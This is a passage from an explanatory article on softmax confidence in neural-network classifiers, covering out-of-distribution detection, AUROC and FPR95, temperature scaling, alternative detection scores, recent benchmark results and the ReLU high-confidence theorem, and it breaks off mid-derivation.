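# Softmax confidence: how well it detects unfamiliar inputs, and whether it shows that a model knows what it knows

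## How a classifier produces a confidence, and what counts as an unfamiliar input

A neural-network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as spam and not spam for emails, or the numerals 0 to 9 for handwritten digits. It gives each class a probability and chooses the class with the highest one as its answer. That highest probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the usual measure of the classifier's confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) also proposed, as a baseline, using a low MSP as a warning that an input is unlike the training data.

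How far anyone can trust the alarm depends on where the number comes from, and on what "unlike the training data" means.

### From an image to a probability

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and rabbit, and receives a photograph of a cat. The pixels pass through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. The numbers in the last hidden layer are the image's features. The classifier learns these features in training, which adjusts them only to help tell cats, dogs and rabbits apart. The final layer then computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A feature that responds to slit pupils might have a positive weight for cat and a negative one for rabbit.

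Say the logits come out as 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit. These are not yet probabilities, since they add up to 5, and a logit can just as well be negative. The softmax function raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$ and $K$ is the number of classes. For the cat photograph, the three exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1, with a sum of 58.32, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier answers "cat", and its MSP is 0.936. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the logits already determine the answer, and softmax adds the confidence.

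Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 10 to every logit, giving 14, 11 and 10, multiplies each exponential by the same factor, about 22,000, which cancels in the division, so the top probability is still 0.936. Subtracting 10 from every logit, giving −6, −9 and −10, also leaves it unchanged. A lead of 3 over dog makes cat $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as dog, whatever the two logits are. (The gap is the logarithm of the odds between the two classes, which is where the word "logit" comes from.) The MSP therefore does not reflect the overall level of the logits, and a photograph that gives little support to any class can get the same confidence as a clear portrait of a cat if the gaps are equal. Softmax also assigns no probability to "none of these". The three probabilities must sum to one whatever the picture shows, so the MSP cannot fall below one third.

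Multiplying the logits, however, does change the probabilities. Doubling them to 8, 2 and 0 raises the top probability from 0.936 to 0.997, and halving them lowers it to 0.736, but the answer is "cat" in every case.

Training tends to increase the scale of the logits. The standard training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, which is 0.066 for a probability of 0.936 and 0.003 for 0.997, so the loss keeps falling even after the classifier gets the answer right. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a textbook chapter, works out the extreme case, in which a classifier whose logits are weighted sums of its inputs gets every training example right. Multiplying all its weights by a larger and larger constant then drives the loss towards zero and the probabilities towards 0 and 1, without moving any boundary between classes.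 Some of the difference between a confidence of 0.936 and one of 0.997 may therefore reflect only the scale of the logits.

The same loss also gives a reason to interpret the classifier's outputs as probabilities. If a blurry photograph has a 60% chance of showing a shirt and a 40% chance of showing a T-shirt, the expected loss is lowest when the classifier outputs exactly 0.6 and 0.4. But the expectation covers only the kind of data the classifier trains on, so it doesn't constrain the output for something outside that data, such as a photograph of a teapot.

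### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of these terms in earlier work and proposed one. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if practically all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has practically none. Their example is a picture of a car, which is OOD relative to a dataset of animals.

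Inputs can differ from the training data in more than one way. A simpler classifier might have only two classes, cats and dogs, and learn from sharp photographs of both.

- Show it a blurred cat. The appearance has changed and the right answer is still on the list. This is covariate shift.
- Show it a fox. No answer on the list is right. This is semantic shift, and because a fox looks a good deal like the training animals, it is near OOD.
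- Show it an aeroplane, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, do in their standard example. This is semantic shift too, and far OOD.

A good classifier should still answer "cat" for the blurred cat but decline to classify the fox. For this reason, most work on OOD detection aims at semantic shift and treats the blurred cat as in-distribution. This choice is debatable. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system that goes into use at night. Every category is familiar, but the system's performance could well drop, and its operators would want to know. The choice also makes detection harder. When Zhang and colleagues added images with covariate shift to the in-distribution side of their tests, so that a detector had to accept the blurred cat and still reject the fox,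 all the methods they tried had serious trouble.

The line between near and far is even less clear. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues drew it by content, counting photographs of other objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover too much for content to give a clear line, so they grouped its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. Detectors therefore do worse on near OOD for ImageNet because the group was chosen that way. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats both kinds of shift as matters of degree and measures levels of each, which seems more accurate, though the near and far groups are still commonly used.

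Whether an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the classifier's training data. In *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) use CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, as the unfamiliar data, and then swap the two. Pictures of clothing are near OOD for their classifier of handwritten digits and far OOD for their classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. They also had to remove pictures that belonged to the known classes from another dataset, Tiny ImageNet. They removed 1,207 images when the training data was CIFAR-10 and 2,502 when it was CIFAR-100.

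Whether an input counts as unfamiliar depends on the task as well as the training set. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as those to which a model cannot, or should not, extend its predictions. A classifier of holiday photographs should still work when the camera changes, but the operators of a medical classifier may prefer it to reject any scan that differs from the training scans, even if the disease shown is one of its classes.

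### An ambiguous digit and a shoe

Low confidence would be reasonable if a classifier of handwritten digits were shown a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7, because the image is ambiguous. It would also be reasonable for a picture of a shoe, but for a very different reason, since a shoe isn't a digit.

The trouble with the scrawl lies in the data. Careful people would disagree about it, and a million more training digits would not settle the matter. This is aleatoric uncertainty, from a word for chance. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that it is irreducible only while the problem stays as posed. Measuring something more about each input could reduce it, and for the scrawl a recording of the pen's movement might be enough. The shoe is a problem because of what the classifier has not learned. This is epistemic uncertainty, from a word for knowledge. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch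 and colleagues, 2021) describes it as high for a new kind of input and falling once the training set includes that input. The paper adds that aleatoric uncertainty has a meaning only in-distribution. Scrawls like this one occur among the data, so one can ask how often they turn out to be 7s, but the same question makes no sense for a shoe.

The same group built a dataset around this contrast, Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary handwritten digits with artificial ones that could plausibly be read as more than one digit. Pictures of clothing serve as the unfamiliar inputs. When they trained networks on larger and larger portions of Dirty-MNIST, the average spread of the softmax probabilities over the ten digits stayed roughly the same, as it should if the spread comes from ambiguity in the digits. They estimated epistemic uncertainty from how densely the training examples fill the space of features.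 This density rose with more data, so the estimated uncertainty fell.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows that researchers have used each of the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities, which coincide only in special cases. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, gives the example of a learner that has ruled out every model of the world except two, which contradict each other. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain. The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is still useful for explaining why a confidence is low, as long as nobody expects a single formula to define it. The MSP is only one number, so you can't tell from a value of 0.5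 whether the picture was a scrawl or a shoe. Doubt about which known class fits, which Li and colleagues call label uncertainty, is different from doubt about whether any known class fits.

### Scoring a detector

An OOD detector consists of a score and a threshold. With the MSP as the score and a threshold of 0.8, the detector accepts the cat photograph, which scores 0.936, and flags any input scoring below 0.8. A higher threshold flags more unfamiliar inputs but also more ordinary ones. A fair comparison between detectors therefore can't rest on one arbitrary threshold, and researchers mostly report two figures instead.

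AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen in-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if four digits score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four pictures of shoes score 0.97, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, the digit scores higher in 12 of the 16 possible digit-shoe pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC can also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with right answers in place of the digits and wrong answers in place of the shoes.

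FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. If 950 of 1,000 digits pass and 300 of 1,000 shoes do too, FPR95 is 30%. Lower is better. FPR95 can be high even when AUROC is good, because the threshold must be low enough to accept even messy digits, and any shoe that scores as high as those digits also passes.

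AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every confidence leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't measure calibration, meaning whether answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Papers also differ on which inputs count as "positive". The first version of OpenOOD uses in-distribution inputs, while version 1.5 uses OOD inputs. This choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it changes what FPR95 measures. In version 1.5, FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs.

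Every figure applies to a particular pair of datasets. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted detectors on examples of OOD data. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a simple linear detector on the features reached an AUROC of 0.945 when the test images came from an OOD dataset used in the fitting, but only 0.747 when that dataset was left out. The detector had largely learned to recognise one particular dataset. The plain MSP avoids this problem because it needs no fitting, but a good result on images of shoes, for example, still doesn't show how well it detects other unfamiliar inputs.

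### The two questions

A language model uses the same softmax to predict its next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It computes one logit for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities of the same kind as the cat's 0.936. The probability of the next token is only one of several things that people call a language model's confidence.

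Two questions follow. Does low confidence reveal an unfamiliar input? And does confidence, high or low, show that a model knows what it knows?

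## Maximum softmax probability as a detector

Classifiers are often very confident about inputs they misclassify and about unfamiliar inputs, but usually a little less confident than they are about inputs they classify correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel used this small difference in maximum softmax probability (MSP) to detect both misclassified in-distribution inputs and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Using the MSP requires no change to the network and no extra training.

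### The 2016 tests

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether the maximum softmax probability catches errors by comparing ordinary trained classifiers' confidence in right and wrong answers on their test sets. The AUROC was 0.97 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for CIFAR-100. It fell as the classifiers' error rates rose from 1.7% to 5.0% to 20.7%.

They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, because AUROC does not depend on how rare errors are. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are errors, and recall is the share of errors that the detector flags. For errors on MNIST, the area was 48%, compared with 1.7% for random flagging. So even with an AUROC of 0.97, roughly half of the flagged digits were false alarms, averaged over the possible levels of recall.

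For the OOD task, the test set served as the familiar group, and another dataset or random noise served as the unfamiliar one. The classifier had seen no examples of the unfamiliar group beforehand. These are some of the results:

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean confidence on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes (the SUN dataset) | 72% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 0.97 |
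| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 0.88 |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| 15 newsgroups | Five other newsgroups | 65% | 0.75 |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 81% | 0.80 |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 93% | 0.61 |

The digit classifier's average confidence was 91% on images of random pixels (Gaussian noise), yet the MSP still separated these images from digits fairly well. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed the high confidence to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Later work proved that confidence can approach 100% far from the training data.

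The weakest result came from a network that labels the part of speech of each word in a newspaper article. Its confidence hardly distinguished weblogs from newspapers. Hendrycks and Gimpel marked this case as unusually close to the training data, and it is not clearly a failure. Weblogs contain the same parts of speech as newspapers, so this is covariate shift, and high confidence was reasonable for most of the words. The newsgroup result is more clearly a failure, because the classifier had no labels for the subjects of the five held-out newsgroups, yet a post from one of them scored higher than a familiar post a quarter of the time.

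### Confidence as a number and confidence as a ranking

A classifier can be 91% confident about noise and still have an AUROC of 0.90. Suppose, for example, that three familiar inputs get confidences of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, and three unfamiliar ones get 0.95, 0.88 and 0.85. There are nine ways to pair a familiar input with an unfamiliar one, and the familiar input scores higher in all of them except 0.90 against 0.95. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. The mean confidence on the unfamiliar inputs is also about 0.89, which is far too high for inputs that belong to none of the classes.

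AUROC measures only the ranking. The unfamiliar inputs score high, but the familiar ones mostly score higher, and a threshold of 0.89 would accept all three familiar inputs and reject two of the three unfamiliar ones. A threshold of 0.5, which might seem natural to someone who reads the scores as probabilities of being correct, would reject none of them. The two CIFAR rows for noise in the table show the same effect in real networks. Mean confidence on the noise was 77% for both, but the AUROC was 0.97 for CIFAR-10 and 0.88 for CIFAR-100, because AUROC also depends on how confident each classifier is about its own test images.

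Whether a classifier's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches the classifier's accuracy, depends on which inputs arrive. Suppose a digit classifier is calibrated on digits, but for every hundred digits it classifies at 95% confidence, it also classifies a hundred pictures of shoes at 95% confidence. It then classifies 95 of the 200 inputs correctly, or 47.5%, so its confidence is no longer calibrated even though the classifier hasn't changed. No digit label is correct for a shoe, so the only calibrated confidence for an input known to be a shoe is zero, which softmax cannot produce.

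Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.8 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in telling right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished the two properties, arguing that softmax probabilities are misleading as direct measures of confidence, but that comparing them with the probabilities of ordinary examples is often enough to spot something abnormal.

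### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues recommended in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_j(T) = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and one below 1 raises it, without changing the answer. To choose the temperature, one finds the value of $T$ that gives the lowest average loss on held-out labelled examples from the familiar distribution.

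Temperature scaling often works because training can inflate the scale of the logits after the classifier has learned to get the answers right, and dividing them all by $T$ can undo this. But no single temperature can correct a classifier that is too confident about cats and not confident enough about dogs. And because the examples used to choose $T$ are all familiar, the correction isn't guaranteed to hold for unfamiliar inputs, such as shoes.

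The effect on the ranking depends on the number of classes. With two, there is none. If $g$ is the gap between the two logits, the MSP is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}},$$

which increases with $g$ at every temperature, so the input with the larger gap always comes first and the AUROC cannot change.

With three or more classes, the order can change. Suppose one photograph has logits of 10 for cat, 9 for dog and 0 for rabbit, and another has 10, 8 and 8. Only dog is close to cat in the first photograph, at 1 below, while dog and rabbit are both 2 below cat in the second.

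| Logits | MSP at $T=1$ | MSP at $T=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 0.731 | 0.537 |
| 10, 8, 8 | 0.787 | 0.452 |

At a temperature of 1 the second photograph gets the higher confidence, and at 4 the first does. The extremes explain why. At a very low temperature, only the gap between the top logit and the runner-up matters, and that gap is larger in the second photograph. At a very high temperature, $e^{z/T}$ is close to $1 + z/T$, and the MSP becomes approximately

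$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{KT},$$

where $\bar z$ is the mean of the logits. The ranking then depends on how far the top logit stands above the average, and the first photograph wins because its logit for rabbit is so low. Temperature therefore adjusts how much the weaker classes count, and nothing guarantees that the setting which gives the best calibration also gives the best ranking.

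In practice the change in ranking tends to be small. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of nuts, grains and other foods falling through an industrial sorting machine. The classifiers were already well calibrated on familiar images, with an expected calibration error (an average gap between confidence and accuracy) between 0.4% and 4.8%. The MSP was still a poor detector of unfamiliar images, with an FPR95 of 62.3%. Temperature scaling lowered this to 58.9% and raised the average AUROC from 0.811 to 0.816.

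### What other scores use

Since 2016, researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to the MSP that work on an already trained classifier. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) sorts 21 of them by the part of the network they use. Some use the logits, some use the features, some use both, and some alter the features or the final weights before computing a score from the logits. All of them are meant to use information that the MSP leaves out.

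One thing it throws away is the overall level of the logits. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula for the top class gives

$$\log \mathrm{MSP} = z_{\max} - \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

Each term on the right is itself a detection score. The first is the maximum logit, and the second is the energy score (strictly, the energy is its negative, and some versions include a temperature). For the cat photograph with logits of 4, 1 and 0, the maximum logit is 4 and the energy score is 4.066. The maximum logit minus the energy score is −0.066, and $e^{-0.066}$ is 0.936, the MSP. Subtracting 10 from every logit lowers both scores by 10 but leaves the MSP unchanged, so the two scores can separate an image with strong support for "cat" from one with weak support for every class. They are useful only if the trained network produces lower logits for unfamiliar images, which the formula does not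 guarantee.

ODIN combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input. It first computes the probability of the predicted class, $p_{\hat y}$, and then moves each pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises that probability:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x;T)\right), \qquad S(x) = \max_k\, p_k(\tilde x; T).$$

The score is the MSP of the altered image $\tilde x$. ODIN relies on confidence rising more steeply around familiar images than around unfamiliar ones, and the MSP of the original image does not measure that slope. On the sorting-machine photographs, ODIN let through 33.9% of OOD images, about half as many as the MSP. The comparison somewhat favours ODIN, because Krumpl and colleagues tuned adjustable methods on a validation set that included OOD images, and the MSP has nothing to tune.

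Other scores go back a step, to the features. Let $h$ be the feature vector of an input, $\mu_c$ the average feature vector of the training examples in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis score finds the nearest class:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c).$$

A large distance signals an unfamiliar input. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where training examples vary little. Suppose the features vary independently in two directions, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image two units from the cat average has a squared distance of 1 if it deviates in the first direction and 16 if it deviates in the second.

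There are two common refinements. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the input's distance from the training set as a whole, so that it measures closeness to one class in particular:

$$\min_c \left[(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) - (h-\mu_g)^\top \Sigma_g^{-1}(h-\mu_g)\right],$$

where $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the mean and covariance of all the training features together. Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before doing any of this, so that only the direction of the vector counts.

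The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It compares the input with individual training examples, and takes the distance to the $k$-th closest:

$$r_k(x) = \left\lVert \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert} - \frac{h_{(k)}}{\lVert h_{(k)}\rVert}\right\rVert,$$

where $h_{(k)}$ is the feature vector of that example.

Features can differ in ways that no score based on logits can detect. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, reduces an image's 2,048 features to 1,000 logits when it classifies ImageNet images. The logits are weighted sums of the features, so there are at least 1,048 independent directions in which the features can change without changing any logit. An image could be far from all the training examples in one of those directions and still have exactly the same logits as a typical cat photo.

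The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores need the training data, or at least statistics computed from it, while the MSP needs only the classifier's output. These two scores can also be slow to compute. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured 65 milliseconds per image for relative Mahalanobis++ on ResNet-50, including the time to run the network, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for a score computed from the logits alone.

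### Where the baseline stands in 2026

No rival has replaced the MSP everywhere. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared 18 detectors on ImageNet classifiers under the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol. The backbones, the networks that compute the features, included ResNet-50, which is convolutional, and ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, which are transformers, a newer design. The table gives the AUROC averaged over five OOD datasets, two near and three far.

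| Score | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.825 |
| Maximum logit | 0.775 | 0.843 | 0.811 |
| Energy | 0.724 | 0.840 | 0.781 |
| ASH | 0.522 | 0.887 | 0.454 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.840 | 0.816 | 0.821 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.872 | 0.666 | 0.850 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.879 | 0.870 | 0.878 |

ASH (activation shaping) removes most of each image's features, scales up the rest and uses them to compute the energy score. It is the best of these seven on ResNet-50 and the worst on both transformers. On Swin-T its AUROC is below 0.5, so it usually scores an unfamiliar image as more familiar than an ImageNet image. Pasarkar and Dieng report the same figures for Swin-T, 0.825 for the MSP and 0.454 for ASH. The maximum logit and the energy score keep more information than the MSP but improve on it only on ResNet-50.

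Mahalanobis++ has the best results in the table, beating the MSP by about five to seven points on every backbone. The lead comes mainly from far OOD data. On the two near-OOD datasets with ResNet-50, it scored 0.747, below the MSP's 0.760. With the transformers, it also beat the MSP on near OOD, by about six points on ViT-B/16 and two on Swin-T.

Small differences between the leading methods deserve some caution. For relative Mahalanobis++ on ResNet-50 with the same five OOD datasets, Pasarkar and Dieng report an average AUROC of 0.853, while Shin and Kim report 0.814. This gap of about four points is larger than the improvement reported for many new methods. The two papers' results for the MSP, written as percentages, match to two decimal places. This consistency is one practical advantage of a baseline with nothing to adjust.

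The MSP also works better when combined with other information. Shin and Kim scored how unusual an image is along the 16 directions in feature space that are most characteristic of its predicted class. Adding this score to the MSP raised its near-OOD AUROC on ViT-B/16 from 0.735 to 0.781. Adding it improved near-OOD detection for all 18 detectors on all seven backbones they tried, so even the best existing scores lacked some useful information.

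#### Images from inside ImageNet

The hardest recent test uses mislabeled images from ImageNet itself. Rozumnyi and colleagues started with validation images that an earlier project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators examined each one, using reverse image search and descriptions from a language model, and kept only those showing something they could identify that was not among the classes. One image, labeled as an electric ray in ImageNet, shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. The resulting dataset, Fi-ImageNet-1k, has 655 images of 522 kinds of thing. More than half show a close relative of the labeled class, such as another breed or a species of the same genus.

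Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on each of eight backbones. The best combination, relative Mahalanobis++ on a network with 6.7 billion parameters, had an FPR95 of 64.4%, so it still accepted almost two thirds of the unfamiliar images. The MSP's FPR95 ranged from 70.5% to 85.8% depending on the backbone. Choosing a better score usually helped only modestly. On ResNet-50, for example, the best detector had an FPR95 of 80.2%, compared with 85.8% for the MSP.

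These images are an extreme case by construction, because people had already mistaken them for members of the known classes. On NINCO, an existing benchmark whose makers checked every image for hidden members of the ImageNet classes, the best detector on one of the stronger backbones let through 16.9% of the images, compared with 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. But a classifier of species or products is likely to encounter such lookalikes.

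A further experiment suggests that the missing ingredient is often a list of alternatives. Some models learn from pictures paired with text, and classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. It is easy to give such a model extra names that are not among the classes. The score is then the share of the total similarity that goes to the real classes:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c)}{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c) + \sum_{m} a(x,\hat t_m)}.$$

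Here $a(x,t)$ is the exponentiated similarity between image $x$ and name $t$, the $t_c$ are the class names, and the $\hat t_m$ are the extra names. This resembles a softmax with "none of these" options added to the denominator. For the model SigLIP2-g, the best score without extra names had an FPR95 of 71.8%. Adding 20 lookalikes of each class, suggested by a language model, lowered it to 51.3%. When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the true names of the objects in the unfamiliar images, it fell to 6.0%. Nobody could use the last version as a detector, since it requires knowing in advance what will turn up, but it shows that the model's features distinguish the barb from the ray.

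#### Sorting machines and medical images

ICONIC-444 tests the other extreme, with images that nobody would confuse with the training classes. The dataset has 3.1 million photographs of 444 kinds of object. Krumpl and colleagues trained classifiers for four tasks, such as distinguishing 12 varieties of wheat. They then tested the classifiers on other foods, non-food objects such as glass and stones, ordinary photographs from ImageNet and similar collections, and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken camera.

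The MSP barely improved as the images became stranger. Its FPR95 was 68.8% for other foods, 60.7% for non-food objects, 57.2% for ordinary photographs and 62.4% for synthetic images. For GRAM, a detector that uses correlations between activations in the intermediate layers, the corresponding figures were 35.7%, 19.8%, practically zero and 0.4%. The unfamiliarity was thus easy to detect from the network's internal activations, but not from its confidence.

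Krumpl and colleagues also set a stricter threshold that accepts 99% of familiar images, because a food producer can't afford to throw away 5% of good product. At that threshold the MSP let through 81.5% of unfamiliar images and came 20th of 22 methods. The MSP's rank relative to other methods depends on the measure. The maximum logit did better than the MSP at the 95% threshold, with an FPR95 of 54.2% against 62.3%, but worse over all thresholds together, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.811.

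Unfamiliar medical images that resemble the training data can be hard to detect, even for methods designed to do so. In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) compared six methods on photographs of the retina, skin lesions and samples of bowel tissue. All six used unrelated images as example outliers during training, unlike plain MSP detectors. When the unfamiliar inputs were everyday photographs, the best method separated them almost perfectly. When they were conditions or tissue types left out of the training set, the AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.69 across the six methods and three datasets. For skin lesions, no method got above 0.54, which is little better than guessing. The training sets were also deliberately unbalanced, with up to 50 times as many examples of common classes as of rare ones. This makes the task harder because a rare disease can look as unfamiliar to the network as a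 new one.

### Why the order changes with the network

Each score depends on some regularity in a trained network's features or logits, and networks differ in which regularities they have. Pasarkar and Dieng explain the collapse of ASH this way. Methods that rescale activations assume that familiar images produce higher activations on average than unfamiliar ones. That assumption need not hold for transformers, and where it fails, rescaling can bring the two groups' scores closer together or even reverse their order.

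The Mahalanobis distance did poorly on ResNet-50 for a different reason, mainly that differences in length between feature vectors swamped the differences in direction. Dividing the vectors by their length raised its AUROC from 0.666 to 0.870, while the same step added less than a point on ViT-B/16. Measuring distance from the training classes was a sound idea, but the raw features were poorly suited to it.

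Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on convolutional networks trained from scratch and on transformers pretrained on other images. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far. For the convolutional networks, the energy score and the maximum logit were usually among the best on near OOD, while scores based on the geometry of the features did better as the images became more distant. For the transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. Scores computed from the probabilities, including the MSP, remained the best at catching ordinary errors.

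They relate these differences to neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. The features of each class cluster tightly around their average, the class averages spread out evenly, and the final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average. In a strongly collapsed network, an image's position relative to the class averages and the boundaries between them is very informative, so scores that measure it do well. The convolutional networks were close to this state, unlike the transformers.

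The training recipe affects detection even when the architecture stays the same. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe an earlier experiment in which Krumpl's group tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. No detector was best for all of them. Average detection improved with the accuracy of the classifier up to a point, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the data matter too, because the uniform photographs from a sorting machine produce orderly features that suit distance-based scores, whereas methods such as ASH were developed on ImageNet and do best there.

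If the best score depends on measurable properties of the network, it might be possible to choose one without any OOD examples. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple model to do this from eight measurements of neural collapse. They fitted it on one family of convolutional networks, then used it to pick a shortlist of scores for each network in another family. The gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best available score was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed choice. But on 47 ImageNet models, and on the transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

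## High confidence far from the training data

The unfamiliar images in these benchmarks come from existing collections or simple random noise. Confidence can be much higher on images found by deliberate search. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for such images with an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps whichever gets the highest probability for each class. For a classifier of handwritten digits, every run produced unrecognisable images for all ten digits in fewer than 50 generations, each classified with at least 99.99% confidence.

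A classifier with ImageNet's 1,000 classes was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 22%, although images that looked like television static reached 99% for 45 of the classes. A version of the algorithm that evolves regular patterns raised the median to 88%. Many of those patterns contain a distinctive feature of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball".

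Nguyen and colleagues think fooling images get high confidence because a classifier learns only where one class ends and another begins. The region it assigns to "baseball" can be far larger than the part containing photographs of baseballs, so an image deep inside that region can get high confidence without looking like a baseball. Adding fooling images to the training set as an extra class helped on ImageNet, where new fooling images then reached a median confidence of only 11.7%. Repeating this process for fifteen rounds did not help with the digits.

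A search like this can prove that fooling images exist, but it can't show how often a classifier would encounter one, or whether the problem is limited to particular networks or affects a whole type of network.

### The theorem for ReLU networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the classifier's confidence arbitrarily close to 1. The problem is therefore general, and finding such inputs requires no search. The theorem covers networks, such as ResNet-50, whose hidden units use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

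The proof starts from the fact that each hidden unit is either on (positive) or off (zero). As long as no unit switches, every layer only multiplies its input by fixed weights and adds constants, and a chain of such steps reduces to a single one:

$$z(x) = Vx + b.$$

Here $z(x)$ is the list of logits, $V$ is a matrix with one row per class, and $b$ is a list of constants. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns of on and off units, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with its own $V$ and $b$. This makes $z$ a piecewise affine function. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

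Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it in a straight line away from the origin, which for an image is the all-black picture. The input can't leave a region and come back, because each region is convex and would also contain the whole stretch in between. There are finitely many regions, so the input eventually enters one that it never leaves.

In that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows:

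$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + b_k,$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. The class with the largest slope $v_k \cdot x$ must eventually take the lead, whatever the constants are, and from then on its lead over every other class keeps growing. Its probability is

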